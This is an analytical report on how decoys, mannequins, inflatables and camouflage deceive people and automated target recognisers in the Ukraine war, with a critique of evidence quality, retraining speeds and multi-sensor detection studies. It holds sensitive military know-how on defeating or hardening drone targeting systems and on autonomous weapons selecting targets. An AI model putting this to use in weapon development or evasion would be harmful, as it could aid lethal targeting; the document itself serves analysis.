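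According to Meduza, the drone was flying in a group of about six, none of which was transmitting. The drones carried cameras but no antennas for contact with an operator. Investigators found Nvidia Jetson Orin computers in them, small modules that cost a few hundred dollars. The computer in the Zaporizhzhia drone was unencrypted, so Ukrainian experts could examine its stored terrain images and code that they said listed the kinds of target the drone would attack.

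The missing antenna is strong evidence that nobody steered the drone at the end. It is weaker evidence of recognition, because a drone can follow stored terrain images without recognising anything. For the propane tanks, the public has to rely on the Ukrainian reading of the code. Nvidia confirmed the type of computer from the newspaper's photographs, but the photographs show modules from two other drones. If the Ukrainian account is right, the developers had put a civilian object on the target list, and the software had not mistaken it for a military one.

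Ukraine's military intelligence agency said in June 2025 that Russia's V2U drone searches for and selects targets itself, using the same make of computer. Some videos of Russia's Lancet drone from late 2023 onwards show a box fixed on the target, which suggests that software was tracking it, though a pilot may have placed the box. The maker, ZALA, has advertised automatic recognition for a later version, but a strike video alone can't confirm that the drone recognised its target.

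Helsing, the German maker of the HX-2, said in December 2024 that the drone could search for, re-identify and engage targets without a data link, while a person remained involved in critical decisions. "Re-identify" suggests that a person may already have picked the target from earlier images. If so, a decoy would have to fool that person first, and the recogniser would only have to find it again.

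Ukraine has also tried full autonomy. According to InternetUA, relaying New Scientist, the drone developer Oleksandr Kokhanovskyi claims that drones in an experiment near Bakhmut lost contact with their operators on entering a set area, then searched for targets and attacked them unaided. Afterwards the developers found destroyed equipment and dead Russian soldiers there. Others were also fighting in the area, so this doesn't prove that the drones did the damage, nor does it show what else they attacked. The date is also unclear, because the article puts the test about two years before June 2026 but also during the Ukrainian counteroffensive, which took place in 2023. More recently, according to Meduza, the former defence minister Mykhailo Fedorov said that Ukrainian forces were testing systems in Crimea that select targets independently.

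Much of the software works at analysts' desks instead of on drones. Ukraine's defence ministry says that AI saves analysts up to 90 per cent of the time they spend looking for signs of the enemy in photographs and video, as Компьютерное Обозрение's *Штучний інтелект заощаджує до 90% часу військових аналітиків на пошук ворожих цілей* reported in August 2026. This figure measures speed, so it would be the same if the software had marked a plywood howitzer and the analyst had accepted it as real.

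### A scale of evidence

A maker's claim is the weakest evidence about a decoy, because makers want to sell and have rarely seen how the decoy looked on the enemy's screen. A statement by one side's army is a little better, since its soldiers may have been present, but the army decides what to release. Its statements deserve more weight when they go against its own interest.

A strike video shows a munition flying at an object, but it seldom shows who or what selected that object. If the camera is on the munition, the video ends before anyone can see whether the wreckage is steel or plywood. Independent imagery, such as a commercial satellite photograph, can help settle what the object was and whether it was hit, but not why it was hit.

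The most useful evidence would be a record of every decoy in one area over a fixed period, including how many the enemy noticed, how many it attacked, and whether a person or a recogniser made each choice. Where a recogniser made the choice, the record would also include the label and score it assigned and the declaration threshold. Nobody appears to have published such a record from Ukraine.

*Russische Attrappen im Ukraine-Krieg* (Brüggmann, 2026), a German newspaper report, cites a finding by the trade-data platform Import Genius that Russia had imported about €110 million worth of fighter aircraft, helicopters, tanks, air defence systems and artillery, mostly from China. Their customs code indicated that they were made of plastic sheeting. Trade records are independent of both armies' press offices, so this is good evidence that Russia is buying inflatables on a large scale. It doesn't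 show how many of them Ukrainian drones have mistaken for real equipment.

### Wooden launchers and inflatable tanks

In August 2022 the Washington Post reported that Russia had fired at least ten Kalibr cruise missiles at wooden copies of the HIMARS rocket launcher in the first weeks after the real ones arrived. This is the best-known decoy success of the war, and nobody has reported that it involved automated target recognition. Euromaidan Press' *Masters of illusion*, which retells the story from a Ukrainian investigation, puts the price of a Kalibr at $6.5 million, so ten would have cost about $65 million. At the time, Moscow was announcing the destruction of HIMARS launchers almost daily.

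Ukrainian forces also moved the copies to find out who was reporting their positions. This exposed Russian observers on the ground, so people supplied at least some of the locations. No public list of launches and impacts supports the figure of ten missiles, which is one side's statement that a newspaper found credible.

Ukrainian volunteers and companies later made decoys in quantity. One group sent about 200 dummy Stugna anti-tank missiles to the front and cut the price of each from $100 to $30. The steel company Metinvest announced in August 2023 that it had made more than 250 dummy radars and howitzers, and said that Russia had destroyed a copy of a Malakhit radar. These figures come from the makers and count decoys produced, so they don't show how many Russia hit.

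In March 2024, Russian military bloggers boasted that their side had captured a dummy Sentinel radar after the Ukrainian withdrawal from Avdiivka, and they called it extremely realistic. Their praise is better evidence of its appearance than its maker's would be. But the decoy was still there to capture, so perhaps nobody had attacked it, either because Russian observers had recognised it as a decoy or because they had never seen it.

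Inflatable decoys raise similar problems. In Forces News' *From bouncy castles to the battlefield*, the decoy designer Viktor Talanov discusses a Russian video of a drone closing in on an apparent Ukrainian M270 rocket launcher, which he identifies as one of his own inflatables. He should be good at recognising his own designs, and if he's right, whoever or whatever selected the target was deceived. But he also sells such decoys, and Forces News doesn't identify the drone or say whether a person or software chose the target. Any mistake could have been a pilot's, a recogniser's, or both.

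Accounts of inflatables also disagree about quality. Forces News finds Chinese decoys not very convincing, whereas Brüggmann describes the largely Chinese imports as sophisticated enough to imitate heat and radio emissions and to deceive radar. Chinese makers may have improved between the two articles. Neither article gives measurements from a thermal camera or a radar. Forces News also confuses the two sensors when it writes that a built-in heater gives an inflatable an infrared signature that looks real "on radar", because a heater does not improve a radar echo.

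Claims about the benefit of decoys tend to be stronger than the evidence supports. Euromaidan Press reports an estimate by unnamed experts that systematic use of decoys could cut equipment losses by 30 to 50 per cent. It also says that every destroyed dummy of a Patriot air defence system represents a real one preserved, but this is true only if the missile would otherwise have hit a real Patriot. Sometimes the enemy had not found the real one, and would have fired at something else or not at all.

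Cheap drones have also changed the cost of hitting a decoy. *Inside Ukraine's most disruptive deep strike battlefield weapon* (Udinmwen, 2026) puts the price of a Hornet drone at $5,000, so an army could buy 13,000 of them for the price of ten Kalibr missiles. A $5,000 drone that hits a $30 dummy still costs the attacker more than the defender. But an attacker with thousands of such drones can hit false targets much more often, and has less reason to check a target before striking. Decoys may therefore draw more fire than they did in 2022, while each hit costs the enemy far less.

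### Mannequins beside the road

On 8 November 2026, Militarnyi's *Russia Uses Mannequins to Set Up Decoy Mobile Fire Team Positions* reported a new kind of Russian decoy in occupied territory. Photographs and video from the Telegram channel Exilenova+ showed improvised roadside positions where mannequins in military clothing imitated mobile fire teams, small groups of soldiers who shoot at drones. Russia had posted real teams along its supply routes because of Ukrainian attacks there, and Ukraine had been hunting these teams with drones since at least May.

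The channel's analysts called the mannequins "likely an attempt" to counter drones that find and attack targets by themselves. The footage shows that the dummies exist, but it doesn't show a drone attacking one, and their purpose is the analysts' guess. The Ukrainian news agency УНН nevertheless dropped the "likely" and stated in its headline that the Russians were placing mannequins to fool Ukrainian drones that use AI.

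The origin of the footage is also unclear. DonPress' *Z-канал показал, как армия рф пытается обмануть украинские дроны* (2026) credits a pro-Russian channel instead of Exilenova+. One channel may have copied it from the other. If the footage came from the Russian side, someone there was willing to show the trick to the enemy, which would be odd if the decoy was meant to work for long.

The mannequins have at least two other plausible purposes. They could protect traffic without drawing any strikes, because a pilot or planner who believes that a machine-gun team is guarding a stretch of road may choose another route. They could also draw attacks from ordinary piloted drones. A recogniser trained to find people might well classify a clothed mannequin as a person in a daylight image, where shape and clothing are most of the available evidence. On a thermal camera, an unheated mannequin should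 look much colder than a living soldier on a November night. Neither army has published a test with both kinds of camera, though one would be easy to arrange.

A Russian officer has reported success with mannequins elsewhere, in the town of Kostiantynivka. In September 2026 Lenta.ru relayed the officer's interview with Красная звезда, the Russian defence ministry's newspaper. The officer, a battalion chief of staff with the call sign Irgiz, said that troops had entered the town with mannequins in camouflage and that the trick had helped them advance. This is one side's claim, and it does not show that a machine mistook the mannequins for soldiers.

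### A dummy launcher left in view

Russian troops seem to have put out a dummy Kozerog launcher mainly to keep Ukrainian drone crews looking in the wrong place, whereas most decoys are meant to draw an attack. Defense Express' *russian Forces Use Decoy Kozerog Launcher to Mislead Ukrainian Drone Reconnaissance (Video)* reported on 2 December 2026 that Ukraine's 42nd Brigade had found the dummy and published footage of it. According to the brigade, Russian troops leave such dummies visible near real equipment that they hide much better.

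Oleksii Falin, the brigade's spokesman, said that when Russian artillery fires, Ukrainian drone operators try to trace the shot to the gun that fired it. They may find the exposed dummy first, and if they accept it, they stop looking before they reach the real gun. Falin also described a damaged Russian tank that its crew had camouflaged to look like the one that had just fired. The working tank stood in a shelter nearby under much better camouflage.

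Both tricks are aimed at human operators, who are searching for a particular weapon and have a reason to stop once they see the decoy. A recogniser scores every object in the frame, so a conspicuous dummy doesn't lower the score of the gun behind it. The tricks could still work indirectly against systems that use a recogniser. A drone that attacks the first target above its threshold would be wasted on the dummy, and an analyst who sees one box marked "launcher" might not ask for a second pass.

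The damaged tank would be an especially difficult test for a recogniser because it is a real tank, with the shape and radar echo of one. The label "tank" would be correct, but it would be a mistake to treat it as a tank that can fight. The recogniser may be unable to tell the difference unless its training distinguished wrecks from working vehicles.

The footage shows that the brigade recognised one dummy, but not how many others its drones had attacked. Units have more reason to publish footage of decoys they expose than of decoys that fool them. Falin's account is still useful because he concedes that the tactic is somewhat effective against his own side. The tactic also carries the risk, described in the US Army's 1999 manual, that an exposed dummy will prompt the enemy to search nearby.

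### Decoy drones on the radar screen

Russia's largest deception effort is in the air and has little to do with image recognition. Associated Press' *Operation False Target*, a November 2024 investigation, described how Russia mixed unarmed drones with armed Shaheds to exhaust Ukrainian air defences. The factory producing both was then making about 40 decoys and 10 armed drones a day. Maurin names two kinds of decoy, the foam Gerbera and the wooden Parodiya, and says they cost less than $10,000 each. The AP report estimates that an armed drone costs $50,000.

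The decoy drones only partly deceive Ukrainian air defence crews. By late 2024 the crews knew that more than half of the incoming drones were unarmed, but not which ones. Colonel Yurii Ihnat, a Ukrainian air force spokesman, told AP that each was "just a point on the radar", with a speed, direction and altitude. Since any of them might carry explosives, the crews had to try to stop them all. Tank crews in the US Army's 1993 decoy test also fired at some targets they believed to be false. Air defence crews have much less choice, because an armed drone they ignore could destroy a block of flats.

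AP's report on decoy drones had better evidence than most reports on ground decoys, including fragments at a Ukrainian military laboratory, briefing data and an anonymous source familiar with Russian production. It shows that radar operators couldn't tell decoys from armed drones. A camera close enough to see the airframe might work better, although one Ukrainian marksman told AP that from the ground he couldn't know what a drone carried until he had shot it down.

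### What the public doesn't see

Published cases give a distorted picture of how often decoys work. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a brigade puts out 100 decoys. The enemy never notices 60 of them, recognises 30 as fakes and attacks 10. The brigade publishes 8 of the 10 attacks, and the enemy publishes 2 of the 30 fakes it recognised. Decoys worked in 8 of the 10 published cases, but the enemy attacked only 10 of the 40 decoys it noticed, and 10 of the 100 overall.

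Both sides may also exaggerate, because each can gain from the same strike. The attacker can claim it destroyed a launcher, while the defender can claim the missile was wasted. The defender may also call a real loss a decoy, and that claim is hard to disprove from a few seconds of blurred video.

But secrecy also hides successful deceptions, because an army doesn't want the enemy to learn which decoys work. The Ukrainian General Staff refused to discuss decoys with the journalist whose investigation Euromaidan Press summarised, and Metinvest stopped commenting after Western newspapers covered its workshop. Mistakes by recognisers are probably even less likely to become public, because the army using the software would reveal a weakness that the enemy could exploit the next day, and the developer would advertise a fault. The lack of public cases is therefore only weak evidence that machines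 are seldom deceived.

Kosovo shows that claims about strike damage can differ widely even when the attacker has cockpit video and later gets access to the ground. NATO bombed Yugoslav forces for 78 days in 1999. When the campaign ended in June, General Hugh Shelton, the highest-ranking American officer, estimated their losses of tanks, armoured personnel carriers, artillery and mortars. A NATO team then visited the sites and combined what it found with cockpit video, other imagery and witness accounts. The Pentagon gave the results to Congress in its *Kosovo/Operation Allied Force After-Action Report* (2000). In May 2000, Barry and Thomas published much lower figures in Newsweek's *The Kosovo Cover-Up*, attributing them to a suppressed US Air Force report.

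| | Estimate in June 1999 | Hits in the official assessment | Destroyed, according to Newsweek |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tanks | about 120 | 93 | 14 |
| Armoured personnel carriers | about 220 | 153 | 18 |
| Artillery and mortars | up to 450 | 389 | 20 |

The official check reduced the wartime estimates by 14 to 30 per cent, and the Newsweek figures would reduce them by about 90 per cent or more. US officials stood by the higher numbers. Part of the gap arises because the NATO team could count a hit without a wreck if other evidence supported it, and Yugoslav troops had had time to tow damaged vehicles away. The Pentagon conceded that the assessment gave no data on how badly the targets were damaged or what share of all the vehicles they represented.

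Yugoslav troops in Kosovo used decoys similar to those seen in Ukraine. Barry and Thomas describe guns made from logs and old truck wheels, and a missile launcher made from the metal-lined paper of milk cartons. Pilots and analysts chose those targets, so Kosovo provides no evidence about recognisers. But it does suggest caution about strike counts from Ukraine, where the two armies are still fighting over the ground and no joint team can inspect it. Even a good-faith count by the side that dropped the bombs may be well off, and two careful counts can differ severalfold if only one requires a wreck as evidence.

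### A fake radio call at Pokrovsk

One of the clearest first-hand accounts of deception in this war involves a false radio call. On the night of 5 January 2025, Maurin was working in a Ukrainian command post at Pokrovsk. Ukrainian soldiers were due to occupy a trench at the village of Kotlyne the next day, but nobody in the command post knew who held it. Knowing that the Russians were listening, Maurin pretended over the radio to be in the trench and called for help.

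Two minutes later, a drone's thermal camera showed two figures coming out of a bunker with a third, unarmed one, apparently a prisoner. They began to search the trench. The call had made the Russians give away their position. Maurin says the unit later used the same method to pretend it still held ground while it evacuated survivors elsewhere.

This is a participant's account, and Maurin's company, Fog Defence, develops decoys. It is still stronger than most decoy stories in one respect, because the deceiver saw the response within minutes and could compare it with the purpose of the call. It also leaves little doubt that the call deceived people, since people heard it and went to check.

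If armies also aimed such deception at automated systems, as Maurin proposes, a successful decoy would put a false target into the enemy's picture of the battlefield, and even a failed one would use up analysts' attention or the software's processing capacity before they rejected it. Maurin calls both effects hypotheses and writes that the effect on automated classifiers is "my proposal, not an observed result". He also points out that many targeting decisions don't pass through an automated system.

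The second hypothesis is more plausible in its claim about analysts' attention than in its other half. A YOLO-type network needs about the same computation for a frame with one decoy as for a frame with fifty, so extra decoys should add little to the computation unless each detection triggers further processing or another flight.

Maurin proposes that an army judge decoys by measuring whether the enemy spends more on attacking a decoy than the decoy cost, and whether the deception gives friendly troops more freedom to act. The army could calculate the first from prices and a count of attacks. For the second, it would need to see what the enemy did next, for example from a drone like the one over Kotlyne. Neither measure would show whether a recogniser had been fooled unless its log was also available. Maurin expects that a false signature may work the first time the enemy's system detects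 it, but that a system trained on confirmed examples will learn to label it as fake.

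## How quickly do retraining and extra sensors overcome a deception?

Developers who have pictures of a new cover can probably retrain a recogniser on it within days or weeks. The fastest published time, about six days, comes from a US Navy programme for finding underwater targets. Nobody appears to have published a retraining time for camouflaged vehicles, or to have measured how well a recogniser retrained on one real cover performs against the next. Extra sensors have raised detection scores in tests on two sets of images, but one set showed scale models and the other seems to have included no military vehicles.

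### From a new cover to a new model

Suppose crews start hanging a new kind of tarpaulin over their trucks, and the enemy's recogniser misses most of the trucks. The first delay is in discovering the failure, because a person has to notice a missed truck in the video or search old recordings for one. A person can easily spot a truck painted in stripes, but a good net may hide the truck from people too.

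Someone then has to label the pictures. In *MCOD*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2025) report more than 1,800 hours of labelling for their public set of 1,527 camouflage images, or about 70 minutes per image. They traced each object pixel by pixel and went over the outlines several times. Drawing a box around a truck is much quicker. At one minute per box, one person could label 2,000 images in a working week.

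The developers train the model on both old and new pictures, test it and load it onto the drones. When the crews see their losses rise again, they change the tarpaulin.

Todd Humphreys told RFE/RL that any one paint scheme would be useful only briefly. Developers would have to retrain the recogniser on thousands of images of dazzle-painted vehicles, after which the Russians could change the paint and restart the cycle. Fewer images may be enough, since the Dutch team that edited artificial camouflage into its training pictures recovered more than half of the performance lost under foliage and nets with only 360 original photographs. Lauren Kahn, an analyst at Georgetown University, told Modern Ghana that Ukraine could update its algorithms once it had encountered enough of the painted trucks. If so, a pattern on a handful of trucks should stay useful longer than one on a whole fleet.

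Schuyler Moore of US Central Command was more worried about wasted effort. In CSIS's *AI and Advanced Technologies in the Fight* (2024), the transcript of a public event, Moore imagines developers taking six months to teach a model about tyres on aircraft wings. The next day the enemy puts something else on the wings and the model fails again. The military would then spend huge amounts of time on computer vision "with very little to gain". Moore objected to slow retraining and wanted analysts to be able to label images and retrain models without waiting for engineers.

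### How the two sides' speeds compare

If an update takes L days to arrive and the enemy changes the cover every P days, the recogniser is out of date for a share L/P of the time, or always if L is longer than P. Suppose, with invented numbers, that it reports 80 per cent of trucks under covers it has learned and 45 per cent of those under new ones. As long as L is no longer than P, its average detection rate in per cent is

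average = 80 − 35 × L/P

With a new cover every 28 days, the average is 71 per cent if updates take 7 days, but it stays at 45 per cent if they take six months, which is the situation Moore described. It also stays at 45 per cent if updates take a week and the cover changes every week.

The formula assumes that the enemy can change every truck overnight. A brigade that repaints 10 of its 300 trucks a day needs a month, so about 230 trucks would still have the old pattern when an update arrives after a week. Tyres and tarpaulins are much faster to change than paint, while printed nets, which an army buys in bulk and uses for years, are much slower. In DefenseScoop's *Why Centcom wants ‘self-service’ computer vision for warfighters*, Moore compares the time it takes to throw tyres onto an aircraft with the time it takes to train a model. Moore also mentions an opponent who changes cars every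 day, so that a model good at finding a red Toyota has to find a white van.

The formula also assumes, perhaps too pessimistically, that learning one cover doesn't help with the next. RFE/RL suggests that forest-green paint and the "Z" symbol would be obvious cues for a recogniser of Russian vehicles. A recogniser trained on trucks in hundreds of random patterns might learn to rely on shape instead of paint. Newdick writes that it is unclear how hard it would be to overcome an endless supply of dazzle patterns, and nobody seems to have tested this publicly on real trucks. A recogniser that ignores paint might also be worse at telling army trucks from civilian ones of the same shape.

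### Published update times

In 2024 Central Command set a goal that analysts with little technical training should be able to build a working vision model in seven days or less. About 100 companies applied to supply the software, and the command chose five. Moore said that in October 2024 users would try the five products without help from the vendors and grade them mainly on ease of use. Good grades would therefore not have shown that a model built in a week could find a target under a new cover. Moore treated the whole idea as a hypothesis that might be wrong.

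A week may still be too slow for Ukraine. At the same event, the host, Gregory Allen, cited his CSIS colleague Kate Bondar, who says that Russian tactics change every week and that models need to change as often. Allen gave no count of these changes, and many may not affect how vehicles look.

Defense Daily's *Navy, DIU Tout Fast-Paced Retraining Of Automatic Target Recognition For UUVs* reports that at an exercise in autumn 2023 the Navy cut the time needed to update target recognition models for underwater drones by 97 per cent, from six months to a few days. Verdict quotes Commander Eli Ford, a Navy programme manager, as saying the new models covered "an expanded threat environment", so the updates apparently dealt with more than the original threats.

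The software vendor, Domino, gives a slightly different account in *What the Navy AI and Data Strategy Asks of Defense Programs*. It claims that the time to retrain a model fell from 12 months to 6 days, and the time to get one onto the underwater drones fell from 6 months to 6 days. The second reduction matches the Navy's 97 per cent. If one step follows the other, the full cycle takes 12 days. Both accounts may exclude the wait for data on something new. The Navy can put practice mines in the water whenever it likes, but an army can't photograph an enemy's new cover until the enemy uses it.

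Ukraine probably has the best supply of such photographs. In March 2026 it began to open its battlefield data to allies for training drone software, according to Reuters' *Ukraine opens battlefield data access to allies' AI models* (2026). Mykhailo Fedorov, then defence minister, said the collection held millions of annotated images from tens of thousands of combat flights. The Decoder's *Ukraine opens its battlefield data to allies to train AI models* adds that the datasets on the new platform are constantly updated. For a new deception, these updates matter more than the size of the collection, because only pictures taken since the deception appeared can show it.

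It is less clear how much of this material shows camouflaged vehicles. *Over 100 Ukrainian companies are already leveraging Brave1 Dataroom*, from Ukraine's Ministry of Defence, describes a secure platform for training military AI and mentions visual and thermal images of aerial targets, which developers use for drones that intercept other drones. Resilience Media writes that developers can train on a real Russian "turtle tank", a tank with a large metal shell to protect it from drones, or on a camouflaged launcher for Lancet drones. If so, some developers are training on real vehicles under real covers, which the published image studies mostly lack. But this is one outlet's example, and it gives no number of images or test result.

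No Ukrainian developer appears to have published how often it updates its recognisers. A spokesman for Brave1 told RFE/RL that Ukraine was "continuously adapting" to new Russian camouflage but wouldn't discuss specifics. CEPA's *Ukraine's World-Beating Combat Library Opens for Business* puts the front-line innovation cycle at months, or sometimes weeks. That estimate covers military technology in general, so it is only a rough guide to how fast anyone retrains a recogniser.

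Sharing data could also give recognisers the same weaknesses. If 100 companies train on the same pictures, their recognisers may learn the same cues, and a cover that defeats one might then defeat many others.

### Three sensors against scale models

A second sensor can detect a target without training on examples of the cover, if the cover doesn't disguise what that sensor measures. Wang and colleagues (2026) tried this with three cameras on a drone, which recorded polarisation, 25 narrow bands of deep red and near-infrared light, and heat. They collected 3,726 matched sets of images of five scale models: a metal tank, a plastic tank, a metal missile vehicle, a plastic missile vehicle and a jeep. The team acknowledges a gap between these models and real deployments and plans to test real camouflaged targets.

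Each of the three cameras had its own recogniser. Software compared the boxes the recognisers produced and generally accepted a target if at least two agreed on its type and position. The table gives average precision out of 100 under a lenient rule for the position of the box.

| Input | Average precision | Targets found | Reports that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heat alone | 73.1 | 52% | 87% |
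| Near-infrared bands alone | 75.7 | 59% | 92% |
| Polarisation alone | 77.2 | 62% | 92% |
| All three, stacked into one image | 78.3 | 64% | 92% |
| All three, with agreement between recognisers | 82.7 | 70% | 90% |

Out of 1,000 targets, polarisation alone would find 616 and produce about 56 false reports. The three recognisers together would find 704 and produce about 79. The improvement is useful, but the extra sensors may not account for all of it. Stacking the three images into one added only 1.1 points to the score of the best single camera, and most of the gain came with the agreement rule. Three recognisers trained separately on pictures from the same camera might also do better together than one, but the team didn't test that.

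The size of the gain is uncertain too. In another comparison in the same study, polarisation alone scored 73.8 instead of 77.2, and Wang and colleagues don't explain the difference. The drone also carried an ordinary visible-light camera, but the team used it only for reference, so the study can't show how much the special cameras improve on ordinary colour images.

Requiring two sensors to agree works better against decoys than against covers. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each of three sensors detects 60 per cent of real targets and accepts 30 per cent of decoys, and that their errors are independent, which in practice they would seldom fully be. At least two sensors will agree on 65 per cent of the targets and 22 per cent of the decoys, which is better than one sensor on both counts. If a net then cuts the detection rate of two sensors to 20 per cent, the agreement rule finds only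 23 per cent of the targets, although the third sensor still detects 60 per cent. Accepting a report from any one sensor would find 74 per cent of the netted targets, but it would also accept 66 per cent of the decoys.

### What the extra cameras cost

The cameras have to point at the same ground, and the software has to match the boxes in one image with those in another. This is difficult when the target is only about 30 pixels across, because an error of a few pixels can leave two boxes for the same tank with no overlap. Wang and colleagues enlarged very small boxes before matching them. Without that step, average precision fell from 82.7 to 26.0. A knock that moved one camera slightly could have a similar effect, so a field trial should include flights on a drone that has already had some rough landings.

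The whole system took 16 milliseconds per set of images on a computer small enough for the drone, so processing time was less of a constraint than coverage. Judging by the lens and sensor sizes, the thermal camera would cover a little over half the area that the polarisation camera does, so a drone that needs all three kinds of image has to make more passes. The team also warns that motion blur, rapid changes in light, and cloud or fog could reduce performance on faster aircraft.

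Extra sensors can also slow down retraining. Wang and colleagues labelled the targets separately for each camera because the targets' outlines differed between cameras. With three cameras, a new cover could require three sets of labels, and old recordings from ordinary drones would lack the polarisation images needed.

### More colours in parks and gardens

MCOD, the test set that took 1,800 hours to label, provides the clearest comparison between multispectral and ordinary colour images. Li and colleagues used a camera with eight spectral bands to photograph hidden objects in parks and gardens, on grass and paved roads, and among fallen leaves. They describe no military vehicles or camouflage nets. The objects filled 0.43 per cent of the image on average, far more than the models in the drone study.

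Four existing detection programs all scored higher on all eight bands than on ordinary colours alone. The score was the F-measure, which runs from 0 to 1 and falls when a program misses object pixels or wrongly marks others. The best of the four, C2FNet-V2, rose from 0.553 to 0.654. In *Seeing the Unseen*, Gupta and Gupta (2026) built a newer program that scored 0.707 on colour images and 0.805 on all eight bands. They also found that the typical contrast between object and background was about twice as high in the near infrared as in visible light.

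The extra bands raised a good program's score by roughly 0.1. Better software added at least as much, because the newer program scored higher using only colour images than all eleven programs that Li and colleagues had tested on eight bands. An army with a limited budget might therefore gain more from updating its recognition software than from changing its cameras, at least for scenes like these.

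The way Li and colleagues chose their images probably favoured the extra bands. They took more than 4,200 pictures, made composites from three of the bands, and discarded any that were faulty or showed poor camouflage. Gupta and Gupta treat the same three bands as ordinary red, green and blue. If that is right, the selection kept objects that were hard to see in visible light, whether or not they were also hard to see in the near infrared. A modern military net has to work in both, so the extra bands could help much less against one.

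### Testing with deceptions the recogniser has never met

Both groups tested their software on the kinds of object they had trained it on. Wang and colleagues trained on four-fifths of their images and tested on the rest, with the same five targets in both. Li and colleagues deliberately made their training and test images similar, which is sensible for comparing programs. These scores show how well software learns known camouflage, but they do not measure how it would handle a new deception.

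A recogniser that has learned to find striped trucks may have learned to ignore paint, or it may have learned that stripes mean "truck". It would score highly on striped trucks either way. To tell which it has learned, testers need trucks in a pattern the developers have never seen, and striped objects that aren't trucks. A system with more sensors needs the same check. Wang and colleagues used only two of their 25 narrow bands, chosen because they gave strong contrast between known targets and backgrounds, and a new paint might match the background in both.

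Testers therefore have to hold back whole covers and decoy designs from retraining. If they hold back only some photographs of a net, the recogniser will learn that net from the others. In the invented results below, developers retrained a recogniser on striped trucks.

| Share reported as army trucks | Before the update | After the update |
|---|---|---|
| Bare army trucks | 85% | 83% |
| Striped army trucks, used in training | 45% | 80% |
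| Army trucks with swirls, held back | 47% | 52% |
| Army trucks under a new net, held back | 45% | 41% |
| Civilian lorries with bold lettering | 2% | 7% |

Reporting only the results for striped trucks would overstate the value of this update, which hardly helps with the next pattern and may have made nets slightly more effective. It has also more than tripled the risk to civilian lorries. Raising the declaration threshold to bring the civilian rate back to 2 per cent would undo part of the gain on striped trucks. Testers should therefore compare the two versions at the same civilian rate, because an update can otherwise look better just by giving everything a higher score.

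Developers who retrain a recogniser to reject decoys also need to check that it still accepts real vehicles. If it learns to reject an inflatable launcher with smooth sides, it may start to reject real launchers that are clean and newly painted. General David Allvin, then chief of staff of the US Air Force, said in August 2024 that an adversary with advanced algorithms would immediately discount a simple inflatable F-35 (The War Zone, *Russia Covering Aircraft With Tires Is About Confusing Image-Matching Missile Seekers*, 2024). He cited no test, and a recogniser not trained on inflatable F-35s might well accept one.

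A thousand frames of one net held back from training still test only one new deception. If the testers have six covers, they can train six versions of the recogniser, leaving a different cover out of each, and test each version on the cover it missed. This takes more computing but no extra flights. If the six detection rates are close together, the developers have some reason to expect a similar rate with a seventh cover. If the rates range from 20 to 80 per cent, the average is a poor guide to how the recogniser will do on a new one.

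Camouflage makers can estimate how long a net will stay useful by training a recogniser on many pictures of it and then testing the recogniser on new pictures. If detection returns almost to the rate for bare trucks, the net worked mainly because it was unfamiliar, and its protection will last only until the enemy has collected enough images. Any loss in detection that remains after thorough retraining is more likely to come from signals that the net blocks.

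### When a trial result expires

A result such as "the net cut detection to 45 per cent" is valid only for the conditions of the trial. A complete version might read: "On 12 May, version 4 of the recogniser, at a threshold of 0.5, detected 45 per cent of parked Ural trucks under one type of net. The drone used a daylight camera at 600 metres over green woodland, and the developers had not trained the recogniser on this net." The last detail is easy to leave out, but without it readers cannot tell whether the next update is likely to change the result.

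A field trial takes weeks to prepare, so a team that updates its model every week can't run one for each version. Most updates need only a replay of recordings from earlier trials, but testing the model against a new cover or with a new camera requires new recordings.

| Change | Smallest useful retest |
|---|---|
| Retrained model | Replay with bare vehicles, known covers, held-back covers and decoys, and confusers |
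| Declaration threshold | New count from the stored scores |
| Camera, lens or video compression | New flights over bare and covered vehicles, decoys and confusers |
| New cover or decoy at the front | Field test with the current model, including bare and real vehicles for comparison |
| Season or region | New flights over local backgrounds and civilian traffic |

Testers can recount after changing the threshold only if they kept the scores below the old one. They also need to replace the held-back covers from time to time, as with any test set whose results the developers have seen.

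An army may not know that the enemy has changed its camouflage. One warning sign would be a sudden drop in the number of trucks the recogniser reports per hour of flight over a busy road. The drop could also mean that the enemy has moved its traffic, so someone should count the trucks in a sample of the raw video, without the software's boxes. If the trucks are still there, the army needs to test the recogniser again, and the same video can supply the first pictures for retraining it.
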